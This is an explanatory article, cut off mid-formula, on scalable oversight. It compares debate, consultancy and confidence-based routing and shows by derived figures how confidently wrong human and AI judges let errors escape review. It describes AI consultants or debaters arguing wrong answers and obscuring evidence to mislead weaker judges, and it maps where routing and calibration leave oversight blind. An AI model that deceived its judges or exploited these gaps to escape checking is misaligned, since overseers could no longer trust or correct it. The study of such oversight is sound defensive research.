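# Confidently wrong judges and the errors that confidence-based oversight routing leaves unchecked

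## Oversight protocols and the reason to use them selectively

Scalable oversight is the problem of checking the work of an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever does the checking. It arises because chatbots are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. If the raters cannot tell a sound proof from a plausible wrong one, training rewards plausibility. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes two aims of research on this problem: a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and a check at the time of use that catches a model when it asserts something false.

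Oversight needs a judge, the person or weaker AI model that decides whether an answer is correct. Researchers have designed assisted protocols, fixed procedures that give the judge AI help before the verdict. This help takes time and sometimes leads a judge to abandon a right answer. One proposal is therefore to use it only on questions where the judge is unsure.

### One question, three procedures

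StrategyQA is a test set of yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps. One question is "Could a hundred thousand lolcats fit on a first generation iPhone?" A lolcat is a captioned picture of a cat. At about 100 kilobytes each, a hundred thousand lolcats need about 10 gigabytes. The largest first-generation iPhone held 16 gigabytes, and the dataset's answer is yes.

In unassisted answering, the judge sees the question and the two possible answers and picks one.

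In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question it before deciding. A consultant told to argue for "no" might point out that the cheaper iPhones held 4 or 8 gigabytes. This is true, but the judge will learn about the 16-gigabyte model only if they think to ask. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, with a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It also cites earlier experiments in which human judges made many of their errors under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

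Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, puts two AI systems on opposing sides, and the judge picks a winner. Now the debater for "yes" has a reason to mention the 16-gigabyte model. The debater for "no" can reply that the operating system and the apps use part of the space. The hope is that the judge will reject false claims because each debater gains by exposing the other's.

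To score any of the three procedures, experimenters take questions with known answers, withhold the answers from the judge, and count how often the judge is right. For consultancy, they usually run each question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider this a weak baseline, because if debate beats it, that mostly confirms that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They would rather measure how far a protocol favours honesty. Their score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that. If a judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 −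 log 0.6, or about 0.29.

The relevant baseline for selective use of a protocol is unassisted answering, because the judge answers without help whenever the protocol isn't used.

### Mixed results against unassisted answering

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison on a large scale, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million model calls. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.) Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. Four models stood in for human judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5.

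Debate beat consultancy throughout. Whether it beat unassisted answering depended on the task. In three tasks, the debaters quoted from an article that the judge could not see. On these tasks, debate made every judge more accurate than when answering alone, except Gemma 7B, the weakest, which did no better. Judges who read the article themselves did best.

In five further tasks, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, both sides had the same information, and the advantage mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 judged better with debate (p = 0.037, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). The difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debaters no stronger than itself. The ninth task, which used images, showed no significant difference (p =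 0.11).

The researchers also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge decided wrongly because of its own logical errors, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's case. So a judge can see the right argument in a debate and still fail to use it.

Later research has narrowed down when debate helps but has not settled whether it helps in general. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds gains where the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not reliably help AI judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026)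 finds that debate did worse in 10 of 12 conditions than a protocol in which two AI systems work together to settle their disagreement. Weak judges gained most from the collaborative protocol, and debate held up better with stronger judges.

### How help can hurt, and what it costs

A judge who already has the right answer can only lose accuracy by changing it. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens by running the iPhone question through an existing debate system. The first model correctly answered "yes". A second model objected that the operating system and other data take up space, and a moderator accepted the objection and answered "no".

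Most counts of such reversals come from a different kind of debate, in which AI models argue among themselves to improve their own answers. The models are usually of similar strength, they settle disagreements by a vote or through a moderator, and the debate is not used to supervise a system that may be trying to mislead. In oversight debate, the judge is weaker than the debaters, and one debater defends a wrong answer by design. Counts from self-improvement debates therefore illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how a human judge would perform in oversight debate.

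With that caution, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, give a full breakdown for six datasets. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, debate turned 11.9% of all answers from wrong to right and 6.6% from right to wrong. Another 70.0% were right both before and after, and 11.5% were wrong both times. Two rates follow from these figures:

- The correction rate, the fraction of initially wrong verdicts that help turns right, is 11.9 / (11.9 + 11.5) = 51% (derived).
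- The harm rate, the fraction of initially right verdicts that help turns wrong, is 6.6 / (6.6 + 70.0) = 8.6% (derived).

Debate raised accuracy on MedQA as a whole from 76.6% to 81.9%, but it could still lower accuracy on some groups of questions. Suppose a judge starts out right on a fraction *a* of a group, with correction rate *c* and harm rate *h*. Debate then changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*, which is negative when *a* exceeds *c* / (*c* + *h*). At the MedQA rates, this threshold is 0.509 / (0.509 + 0.086), or about 86% (derived), so debate would lower accuracy on questions that the judge already gets right more often than that.

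This accuracy argument for selective use depends on the assumption that the two rates are the same for easy and hard questions, and for sure and unsure judges. The break-even point moves up if sure judges are harder to mislead and down if they are harder to correct.

Human judges are open to the same kind of harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found something similar when people checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. In an early round, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unassisted raters on the items where the AI was wrong. In a later round, after the raters had improved with practice, showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their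 overall accuracy. A one-turn debate format, tested only in the early round, neither helped nor hurt.

Debate also uses more tokens and takes more of a human judge's time. On the six datasets of Fan and colleagues, it used between 3.9 and 6.2 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for, as a single model working alone (derived from their averages per question). Kenton and colleagues ran three rounds with a limit of 150 words a turn, so a full transcript could reach 900 words, which takes nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. By comparison, the unassisted raters in the first round of Jain and colleagues completed 25.2 items an hour, or about 2.4 minutes each, including online research. The tasks differ, but a debate on every item could plausibly more than double the work.

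### Routing by confidence

Confidence-based routing tries to spend that effort where it pays. It has four steps:

1. The judge gives a first verdict without help.
2. The judge reports a confidence, meaning how likely the verdict is to be right, or the system estimates one.
3. A rule compares the confidence with a threshold fixed in advance, say 80%.
4. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the first verdict stands and the question counts as skipped. If it falls short, the question goes to the assisted protocol and the judge decides again.

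A higher threshold sends more questions to debate, so it saves less time. The scheme needs the judge's confidence to track accuracy. The strict form of this is calibration, where, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

The scheme has three versions, which differ in who or what decides that a judge is unsure. In the simplest, the judge chooses whether to ask for help. Nobody has to write down a number, but the judge's threshold for asking can shift with fatigue or pride, and an auditor cannot inspect it.

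In a second version, the judge states a confidence and a rule makes the choice based on it, so whoever runs the system can see and change the threshold. When the judge is an AI model, the rule can use either a confidence the model states or one that engineers compute from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

The third version measures how far a model agrees with itself, without asking the judge anything. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, took the majority verdict, and used the share of samples behind it as the confidence. Where that share was 0.62 or lower, a group of human raters decided instead. The raters judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the model. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%. This study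 routed uncertain cases to human raters rather than to a debate, but the routing logic is the same. The researchers picked 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that scored best on the same set, so the gain might be smaller on a new one.

### Systems that already trigger debate this way

Confidence-triggered debate has been used to help models improve their own answers. In DOWN, a system by Eo and colleagues, one model answers first, and the average probability of the tokens in its response serves as its confidence. If that confidence is above a threshold, the answer is final. Otherwise two more models join, all three see each other's answers and confidence scores, and a vote or a judge model settles the result. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems that includes murder mysteries, DOWN made about 1.4 model calls per question, compared with six for full debate, with similar or better accuracy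 for most models. On StrategyQA, it scored 82.5% with Llama 3.3 70B, against 80.4% for full debate, but with Qwen 2.5 72B it scored 77.7%, against 79.9%. DOWN also skipped debate on the iPhone question because the first model answered yes with confidence 0.95. That answer was correct, and skipping debate removed the risk that the other models would persuade the first to change it.

Several successors appeared in 2026. *HCP-MAD* uses agreement between models as its signal, stopping when two debaters agree and escalating when they deadlock. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* lists routing as an established use of confidence in debate and describes the gains from debate itself as unstable.

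*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) shows most clearly what is lost when only low-confidence cases are debated. Its models classified 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays by whether one statement supports the other, attacks it, or does neither. Debating every pair corrected 249 classifications and introduced 236 errors. Debating only the 332 pairs on which the first model's confidence was 0.70 or lower corrected 84 and introduced 48 errors, and it gave the best score of any threshold tested. The selective approach therefore avoided 188 harmful changes (236 − 48, derived), but it left in place 165 errors that debate would have corrected (249 − 84, derived), because the first model's confidence on those pairs was above 0.70.

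Selective debate can also reduce accuracy. When Fan and colleagues ran DOWN on their six datasets with a fixed threshold of 0.8, it used much less compute than full debate but was less accurate on all six. Wrong answers often came with high confidence, sometimes higher than right ones. Their own system, which uses signs of hesitation in the model's text as well as its confidence, did better. They designed it to leave confidently wrong answers alone because they thought coherent but flawed reasoning is hard to correct through debate.

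*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a leader model answers alone and consults other models, one at a time, only if some token in its answer had low probability or high uncertainty. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the system scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash at about 1,100 tokens a question, while full debate scored 74.8% at about 11,800. The paper also explains why such systems gain accuracy, with a proof that the increase is at least P(unsure) × ρ × δ, where P(unsure) is the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, ρ is the chance that a consulted model brings a correct answer, and δ is the improvement when one does.

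That formula leaves out the questions on which the leader is confident. The leader gives the same answer to those with or without the system, so its errors there cancel out of the comparison, however many there are. In this case, across 2,000 answers to MATH-500 from two models, those with confidence of 0.99 or more were right only 85.5% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong. Answers with confidence below 0.50 were right 50.9% of the time. Confidence therefore did separate better answers from worse ones, which is enough for a gate to raise the average.

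Suppose we ask a human judge to name the capital of Australia, and the judge answers Sydney with 95% confidence. The confidence threshold is 80%, so the rule accepts the answer without a debate. A debater assigned to Canberra could have settled the matter in one sentence by pointing out that the federal parliament sits there. A second judge who also leans towards Sydney, but with only 60% confidence, would see the debate and read that sentence.

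## What a confidently wrong judgment is, and how many escape checking

A judgment is confidently wrong if it is wrong and its confidence reaches the threshold for skipping the debate. At a threshold of 80%, this describes the judge who was 95% sure of Sydney, but not the judge who gave the same wrong answer with 60% confidence. If the threshold had been 97%, the first judge would also have seen the debate, and the mistake would not have counted as confidently wrong. A count of confidently wrong judgments therefore means little without the threshold.

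Confidence-based routing accepts confident verdicts without further review, so every confidently wrong judgment is an escaped error.

### Three ways to count escaped errors

Take a judge with 1,000 questions and a threshold of 80%. The judge answers 800 questions with 95% confidence and gets 40 of them wrong, then answers the other 200 with 60% confidence and gets 80 wrong. The 800 skip the debate. Three figures describe what the debate misses (the vertical bar means "given that"):

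- The escaped error rate is P(confidence ≥ threshold and wrong), the fraction of all questions that end as escaped errors. Here it is 40 / 1,000 = 4%.
- The escape share is P(confidence ≥ threshold | wrong), the fraction of the judge's errors that escape. Here it is 40 / (40 + 80) = 33%.
- The residual error rate is P(wrong | confidence ≥ threshold), the fraction of skipped questions with a wrong verdict. Here it is 40 / 800 = 5%.

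Research on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, uses similar quantities. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use "coverage" for the fraction of questions the model answers and "selective risk" for the error rate among those answers. In routing, these correspond to the fraction of questions left unchecked and the residual error rate. The escape share is the residual error rate times the coverage, divided by the judge's overall error rate: 0.05 × 0.80 / 0.12 = 0.33.

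The residual error rate is the chance that a skipped verdict is wrong, so it is the relevant figure for anyone relying on a single one. The escape share is the fraction of the judge's errors that never go to debate. In the example, even a debate that corrected all 80 low-confidence errors would leave 40, so accuracy could not exceed 96%. A debate that corrected half of the 80 and introduced no new errors would leave 80 errors, half of them escaped. As debate improves, escaped errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

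Raising the threshold cannot increase the escape share, because fewer questions skip checking. The residual error rate usually falls too, but it can rise. Suppose another judge answers 300 questions with 99% confidence and gets 30 wrong, 500 with 90% confidence and gets 20 wrong, and 200 with 60% confidence and gets 80 wrong.

| Threshold | Questions skipped | Escaped errors | Escape share | Residual error rate |
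|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 50 | 38% | 6.3% |
| 95% | 300 | 30 | 23% | 10% |

The higher threshold sends 500 more questions to debate. The judge did best on those questions, with an error rate of 4%, so the questions that still skip debate have a higher error rate on average. This happens whenever the questions a higher threshold adds to debate have a lower error rate than those that still skip it. An operator who watched only the residual error rate would think the change had made matters worse, even though 20 errors that used to escape now go to debate.

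Such reversals can happen only if a judge's most confident answers are not its most accurate. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found signs of this in GPT-4. They grouped its verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers by confidence and compared them with human preferences. With two ways of measuring confidence, agreement did not always rise with confidence. Misconception questions can have a similar effect in people, as the next section explains.

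### Why calibration does not prevent escapes

The first judge above is perfectly calibrated, but a third of its errors still escape checking. It is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence (760 of 800) and on 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence (120 of 200).

A judge is calibrated if P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p*. The residual error rate then equals one minus the judge's average confidence on the skipped questions, so it is predictable, but it is zero only if the judge is certain about every skipped question.

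Calibration doesn't limit the escape share either. A judge who was right on 880 of the same 1,000 questions and reported 88% confidence on every one would also be perfectly calibrated. But with a threshold of 80%, all 1,000 questions would skip the debate and all 120 errors would escape.

The second judge's confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. Separately from calibration, researchers measure how well confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones, often with a score called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where lower is better.

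Calibration error and AUROC can rank two confidence scores in opposite orders. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had language models predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. When Llama 3.1 70B stated its confidence in words on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the calibration error was 0.073 and the AUROC was 0.472. A second confidence score, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its choice and averaged over both orders of the two answers, had a larger calibration error, 0.112, but a better AUROC, 0.736. The second score is more useful for routing, because an operator can adjust the threshold when confidence runs too high, but no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones if both have the same confidence.

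For the same reason, recalibrating a judge may achieve less than it seems to. If engineers lower every 95% confidence to 85% and every 80% to 70%, the order of the questions stays the same. An operator who then lowers the threshold to keep the debate workload constant will skip the same questions and miss the same errors.

### Expected errors, surplus errors and clusters

At 95% confidence, a calibrated judge should be wrong once in 20 answers. Such an error doesn't show that the judge's confidence is faulty, however harmful the error is. Researchers looking for a model's weaknesses therefore often want a narrower definition of "confidently wrong" than "wrong and above the threshold".

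Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, offer one. Earlier search methods for image classifiers had counted every error above a fixed confidence, typically 65%. Bennette and colleagues objected that a method could score well on that count by luck, since 30% of predictions made with 70% confidence ought to be wrong anyway. They defined the target as errors at a rate greater than confidence predicts, and they measured it with the Standardized Discovery Ratio:

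number of errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the predictions checked

If a checker examines 200 verdicts, each given with 95% confidence, the denominator is the expected number of errors, 200 × 0.05 = 10. Finding 10 errors gives a ratio of 1, and finding 30 gives a ratio of 3, or 20 more errors than expected. This surplus describes only the batch as a whole, so nobody can tell whether a particular one of the 30 wrong verdicts was among the expected 10.

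A surplus of errors in a random sample suggests that the judge is overconfident, and a large enough sample can make chance an unlikely explanation. A surplus from a targeted search supports a weaker conclusion, because the search may have found a small cluster of errors among verdicts that are well calibrated overall.

Bennette and colleagues cite an example of such a pocket. A classifier learned to tell cats from dogs using pictures of dark dogs and light cats, and it then labelled light dogs as cats with high confidence. A classifier with this flaw can still be calibrated overall. Suppose it labels 1,000 pictures with 95% confidence and gets 50 wrong, as calibration predicts. The 50 errors include all 40 of the light dogs, so the other 960 pictures contain only 10 errors, about 1%. The classifier's confidence is correct on average, but far too high for light dogs and slightly too low for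 everything else. On the light dogs alone, the discovery ratio is 40 / (40 × 0.05) = 20.

That paper's experiments suggest that real classifiers have such pockets. Bennette and colleagues first calibrated each classifier on separate data, so that general overconfidence would not explain the results. They then looked for pictures whose predicted label changed after a pixel alteration that was unusually small for the classifier's confidence. The classifiers made more errors on these pictures than their confidence implied. The calibration is only approximate, so general overconfidence may still explain some of the extra errors.

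Confidence-based routing sends none of these errors to debate, whether they are among the expected one in 20, part of a surplus, or part of a cluster. But the kind of error affects what an operator can do. If a judge is overconfident in general, the operator can discover this by comparing confidence with accuracy on a labelled sample, and can then adjust the threshold. The same comparison won't reveal the errors on the light dogs unless someone checks those pictures separately, and no threshold can divide them from the other 960, because all 1,000 have the same confidence.

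### Escaped errors in a fact-checking experiment

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues contains enough figures to estimate an escape share for a working system. In this system, an AI judges first and people provide the help.

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was treated as correct. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

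For comparison, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without AI help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right on 80.6% of sentences, though an appendix gives 84.7%. Both figures for the vote are below the AI's 87.7%. Using the vote instead of the AI's verdict on the 280 sentences at or below the 0.62 threshold produced the overall accuracy of 89.3% given earlier.

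In a later experiment, raters could also see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or its verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the first group, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since earlier participants could take part again.

The paper does not report how many errors escaped, but the number follows from its accuracy figures (all derived):

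- The AI was wrong on 12.3% of 1,918 sentences, or about 236.
- It was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 sentences that went to people, or about 111.
- The remaining 236 − 111 = 125 errors lay among the 1,638 sentences that skipped human rating.

The escape share was therefore 125 / 236, so 53% of the AI's errors were in verdicts that no human rater reviewed. Those verdicts had a residual error rate of only 125 / 1,638 = 7.6%. Low-confidence sentences had a much higher error rate, about 40%, but there were far fewer of them.

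The next table shows how little the quality of the human help could change this. The last row is for hypothetical raters who make no mistakes. All counts, and the accuracy in the last row, are derived from the published accuracies.

| Who decides the 280 sentences | Errors among the 280 | Escaped errors | Escaped errors as a share of all remaining errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
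| The AI | 111 | 125 | 53% | 87.7% |
| People without AI help | 80 | 125 | 61% | 89.3% |
| People who see the evidence | 43 | 125 | 74% | 91.3% |
| Perfect raters | 0 | 125 | 100% | 93.5% |

Showing people the evidence removed nearly half of the errors that remained among the 280 sentences. Three quarters of the system's remaining errors were then ones that had escaped checking, so improving human checking further could add at most about two percentage points.

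A higher threshold would have let fewer errors escape checking, but would not necessarily have made the system more accurate. Routing beat the AI alone only at thresholds below about 0.74. Above that, people replaced too many AI verdicts that were already right. If people had rated everything, no error would have escaped checking, but accuracy would have been 80.6%, worse than the AI alone. Letting fewer errors escape improves accuracy only if the second judge is more accurate than the first on the extra questions it receives.

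Jain and colleagues describe the AI's confidence as fairly well calibrated, and the number of errors that escaped checking is consistent with that. If the AI's average confidence on the skipped sentences was about 92.4%, good calibration would mean about 125 errors, which is how many escaped. The researchers broke accuracy down by confidence, which cannot show whether the errors cluster in one kind of claim. There is some reason to suspect they do, because if the AI misreads a type of source the same way every time, all its samples agree and its confidence is 100%.

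It is unclear how far the 53% applies to human judges. The human raters reported their confidence on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but the analysis did not use these ratings. The study therefore does not estimate how many errors would escape checking if people judged first and asked for help only when unsure.

### What "Trust or Escalate" guarantees

A more rigorous approach than tuning the threshold on the test data, as Jain and colleagues did, is to set it so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a well-known version for language models that predict which of two answers people would prefer. It works as follows:

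1. People label a calibration set, which had 500 comparisons in the main experiments.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, such as 0.999, the procedure counts how often the judge disagrees with the human label on comparisons at or above the threshold.
3. From that count, it computes an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, which allows for luck in a small sample.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before the bound exceeds the permitted rate, α.

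The result is the guarantee

P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α,

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. The researchers used δ = 0.1, so the method should meet its target in at least 90% of repetitions. If the first model is unsure, the comparison passes to a stronger one, and if the last model is unsure too, the system gives no verdict.

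On Chatbot Arena conversations, the method met a target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 63.2% of comparisons. Accepting every verdict for which GPT-4's confidence was at least 0.85 met the same target in only 0.1% of splits. The method's guarantee caps the residual error rate at α, provided that "wrong" means "disagrees with the human majority".

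That proviso matters most when the majority of raters are wrong. If they believe something false and the judge confidently repeats it, its verdict counts as correct. Human preference may be the right standard for matters of taste, such as which of two summaries reads better, but on factual questions it can hide the errors that oversight is meant to find.

A later method, described in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), measures error against correct answers instead. A model judges whether another model's answer to a factual question is right. If it is unsure, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. With the error limit set at 10%, one judge, Qwen3-8B, gave verdicts on 63% of a set of trivia questions and was wrong on about 8% of those. With a limit of 20%, a larger model judged about 45% of the trivia questions from memory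 because it was confident enough not to search, so any mistakes among those verdicts were not checked against web evidence.

The escape share can also vary widely under the same cap on the residual error rate. The *SCOPE* experiments held that rate just under 10% for several judges and benchmarks. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B was wrong on 26.2% of comparisons overall, so it had to abstain on most comparisons to stay within the cap. Its escape share was 0.246 × 0.097 / 0.262 = 9% (derived). On RewardBench, Qwen2.5 32B was wrong on only 10.6% overall, so it could accept nearly all comparisons and stay within the cap. Its escape share was 0.983 × 0.098 / 0.106 = 91% (derived).

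Finally, the guarantee is an average over all accepted verdicts. The cat-and-dog classifier above would meet a 5% limit while getting every light dog wrong. Salem and colleagues tested this problem with small language models answering multiple-choice questions. They set one threshold for all questions, with a 10% error limit, and then changed the mix of easy and hard ones. The error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

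The proposed solution is a separate threshold for each group of questions. On a set of school science questions, this kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B. The method also requires at least 30 labelled examples of each group, and someone must define the groups in advance. To define a group for light dogs, they would already have to suspect that fur colour mattered.

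## Common misconceptions, where people are surer when wrong

Human judges can also be confidently wrong about particular kinds of cases, as the cat-and-dog classifier is about light dogs. The clearest candidates are misconception questions, which most people in the judge's population answer wrongly. On these questions, people who answer wrongly tend to be surer than people who answer correctly, so a confidence threshold tends to send correct verdicts to debate and let wrong ones through.

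### Confidence follows popularity

In 1975 the psychologist Asher Koriat asked people to match pairs of words from unfamiliar languages, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English opposites, such as "deep" and "shallow". They were right 58% of the time, and their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 54% for wild guesses to 66% at the top rating. It was unclear how they could tell good guesses from bad ones in languages they had never heard. Koriat suspected that people felt sure of whichever match most others would also choose, and that this match was usually right. The next year he added many pairs that most people matched wrongly, and on those pairs people were surer of their wrong matches than of their right ones.

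Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested the idea on general knowledge. Forty-one psychology students at the University of Haifa answered 105 two-choice questions, many of which he chose because they mislead people, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. He then sorted the questions by how well the students did, and counted a majority only where at least 28 of the 41 chose the same answer.

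| Questions | Number | Answers right | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 35 | 77.8% | 80.6% | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | +0.04 |
| Most students wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

Koriat computed the correlation from every pair of answers in which the same student got one right and the other wrong, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. The correlation is the share of these pairs in which the student was more confident in the right answer, minus the share in which the student was more confident in the wrong one. A value of −0.24 means that students were more confident in the wrong answer in about 62% of these pairs (derived). The students were also more confident on the questions they mostly got wrong than on those where they were split.

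One question that most students got wrong was whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) used the 2008 results to contrast it with a question about the capital of Norway. If two people disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, the surer one is more likely to be right, but if they disagree about Canberra and Sydney, the surer one is more likely to be wrong. Neither paper gives separate percentages for the two capitals, so the capitals are illustrations of a pattern measured across groups of questions.

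The pattern also appears outside trivia. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments, five from other laboratories, on tasks including remembering sentences, comparing the areas of shapes and predicting other people's preferences. In all 16, people were surer when right on the items that most people got right, and surer when wrong on the rest.

Koriat also ran a new experiment in which 120 students answered 62 questions that most got right and 62 that most got wrong, matched for the size of the majority. Average confidence was 70% on both sets, while accuracy was 69% on the first and 31% on the second. The AUROC was 0.600 on the first set and 0.432 on the second, so the reversal was reliable but fairly mild. Over all the questions it was 0.516, barely above chance. When he scored the popular answer as correct, whether or not it was true, the AUROC rose to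 0.591.

### Why a shared mistake feels like knowledge

In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat compares a person answering a question to a statistician drawing a sample. The person thinks of a few considerations, which may be facts, associations or hunches, and picks the answer that most of them favour. The more those considerations agree, the surer the person feels. Confidence therefore estimates how likely the person is to choose the same answer again, but people use this measure of reliability as if it measured truth.

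The second assumption is that people with similar experience have much the same considerations to draw on. Suppose that 70% of the considerations about Australia's capital favour Sydney, and that each person draws three at random and follows the majority. About 78% of people will then choose Sydney, and 44% of those people will have drawn three considerations that all agree. Only 12.5% of the 22% who choose Canberra will have done so (derived, from 0.7³ / 0.784 and 0.3³ / 0.216). The people who wrongly say Sydney are therefore more numerous and, on average, surer. If 70% of the considerations about Norway's capital favour Oslo, the percentages are the same, but the larger and surer group is right.

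Some evidence for this account comes from the 2008 students, who answered every question twice. Their confidence averaged 72.5% in answers they later repeated and 56.4% in answers they later changed. On the misconception questions, they repeated wrong answers more often than right ones and gave them faster. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the considerations. Other psychologists explain the same reversals by the vividness or familiarity of a memory. The choice between these theories matters little for routing, because they all predict that people will be surer of the answers they are more likely to choose.

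*The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) explains why researchers had long thought people were good at telling when they were right. Ordinary sets of quiz questions rarely contain any that most people get wrong, so the popular answer is almost always correct.

Real knowledge seems to add some confidence beyond what an answer's popularity explains. One participant was completely sure of Canberra because he had lived there. When Koriat compared questions with majorities of equal size, people who chose the popular answer were surer than the rest by 15.8 percentage points where that answer was right, but by only 4.8 points where it was wrong.

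### Trusting the surer of two people

If confidence misleads on these questions, relying on the surer of two people should make matters worse. Koriat tested this in 2012 by pairing people of similar accuracy on paper, after they had worked alone, and keeping the surer member's answer to each item. He first rescaled everyone's confidence to the same average and spread so that habitually confident people would not dominate.

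The main data came from two visual tasks, in which people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area. On items that most people got right, the surer member of each pair of people was correct 85.87% of the time, compared with 82.48% for the more accurate member. On items that most people got wrong, the surer member was correct only 19.87% of the time, compared with 26.60% for the more accurate member. Taking the less sure member's answer worked best on those items and was correct 31.89% of the time. General-knowledge questions gave the same pattern.

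Unlike this method, routing usually compares a single judge's confidence with a threshold, not with another person's confidence. Koriat also had people repeat the visual tasks a week later, and kept whichever of each person's two answers came with more confidence. On items that most people got right, this raised accuracy from 81.24% to 82.54%. On the other items, it lowered accuracy from 25.00% to 24.06%, a drop that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The effects were smaller partly because people usually give the same answer both times.

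Discussion between real people did not help either. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat had 40 pairs of students judge lines separately and then agree on a joint answer. On the misconception items, the joint answers were less accurate than the individual ones. When the joint answer was wrong, average confidence rose from 72% before discussion to 80% after. In a second experiment, on geography, discussion again lowered accuracy on these items and raised confidence. So if an oversight team discussed each question before reporting its confidence, the discussion could push a wrong verdict past an 80% threshold.

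However, these pairs differed from a debate because both students often started from the same mistake and neither had the job of arguing against it. Koriat cites research on reasoning problems in which a group member who could demonstrate the right answer often persuaded the others, even when other members were more confident.

### When keeping only confident answers lowers accuracy

Koriat's results are about people choosing between two options. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically when a confidence threshold makes accuracy worse. It studies machine classifiers that abstain when unsure, but the same algebra applies to verdicts that skip debate.

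They combine confidence and correctness in a single number, the margin. If a classifier choosing between two labels gives its choice probability *p*, its confidence on their scale is

*c* = ½ log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

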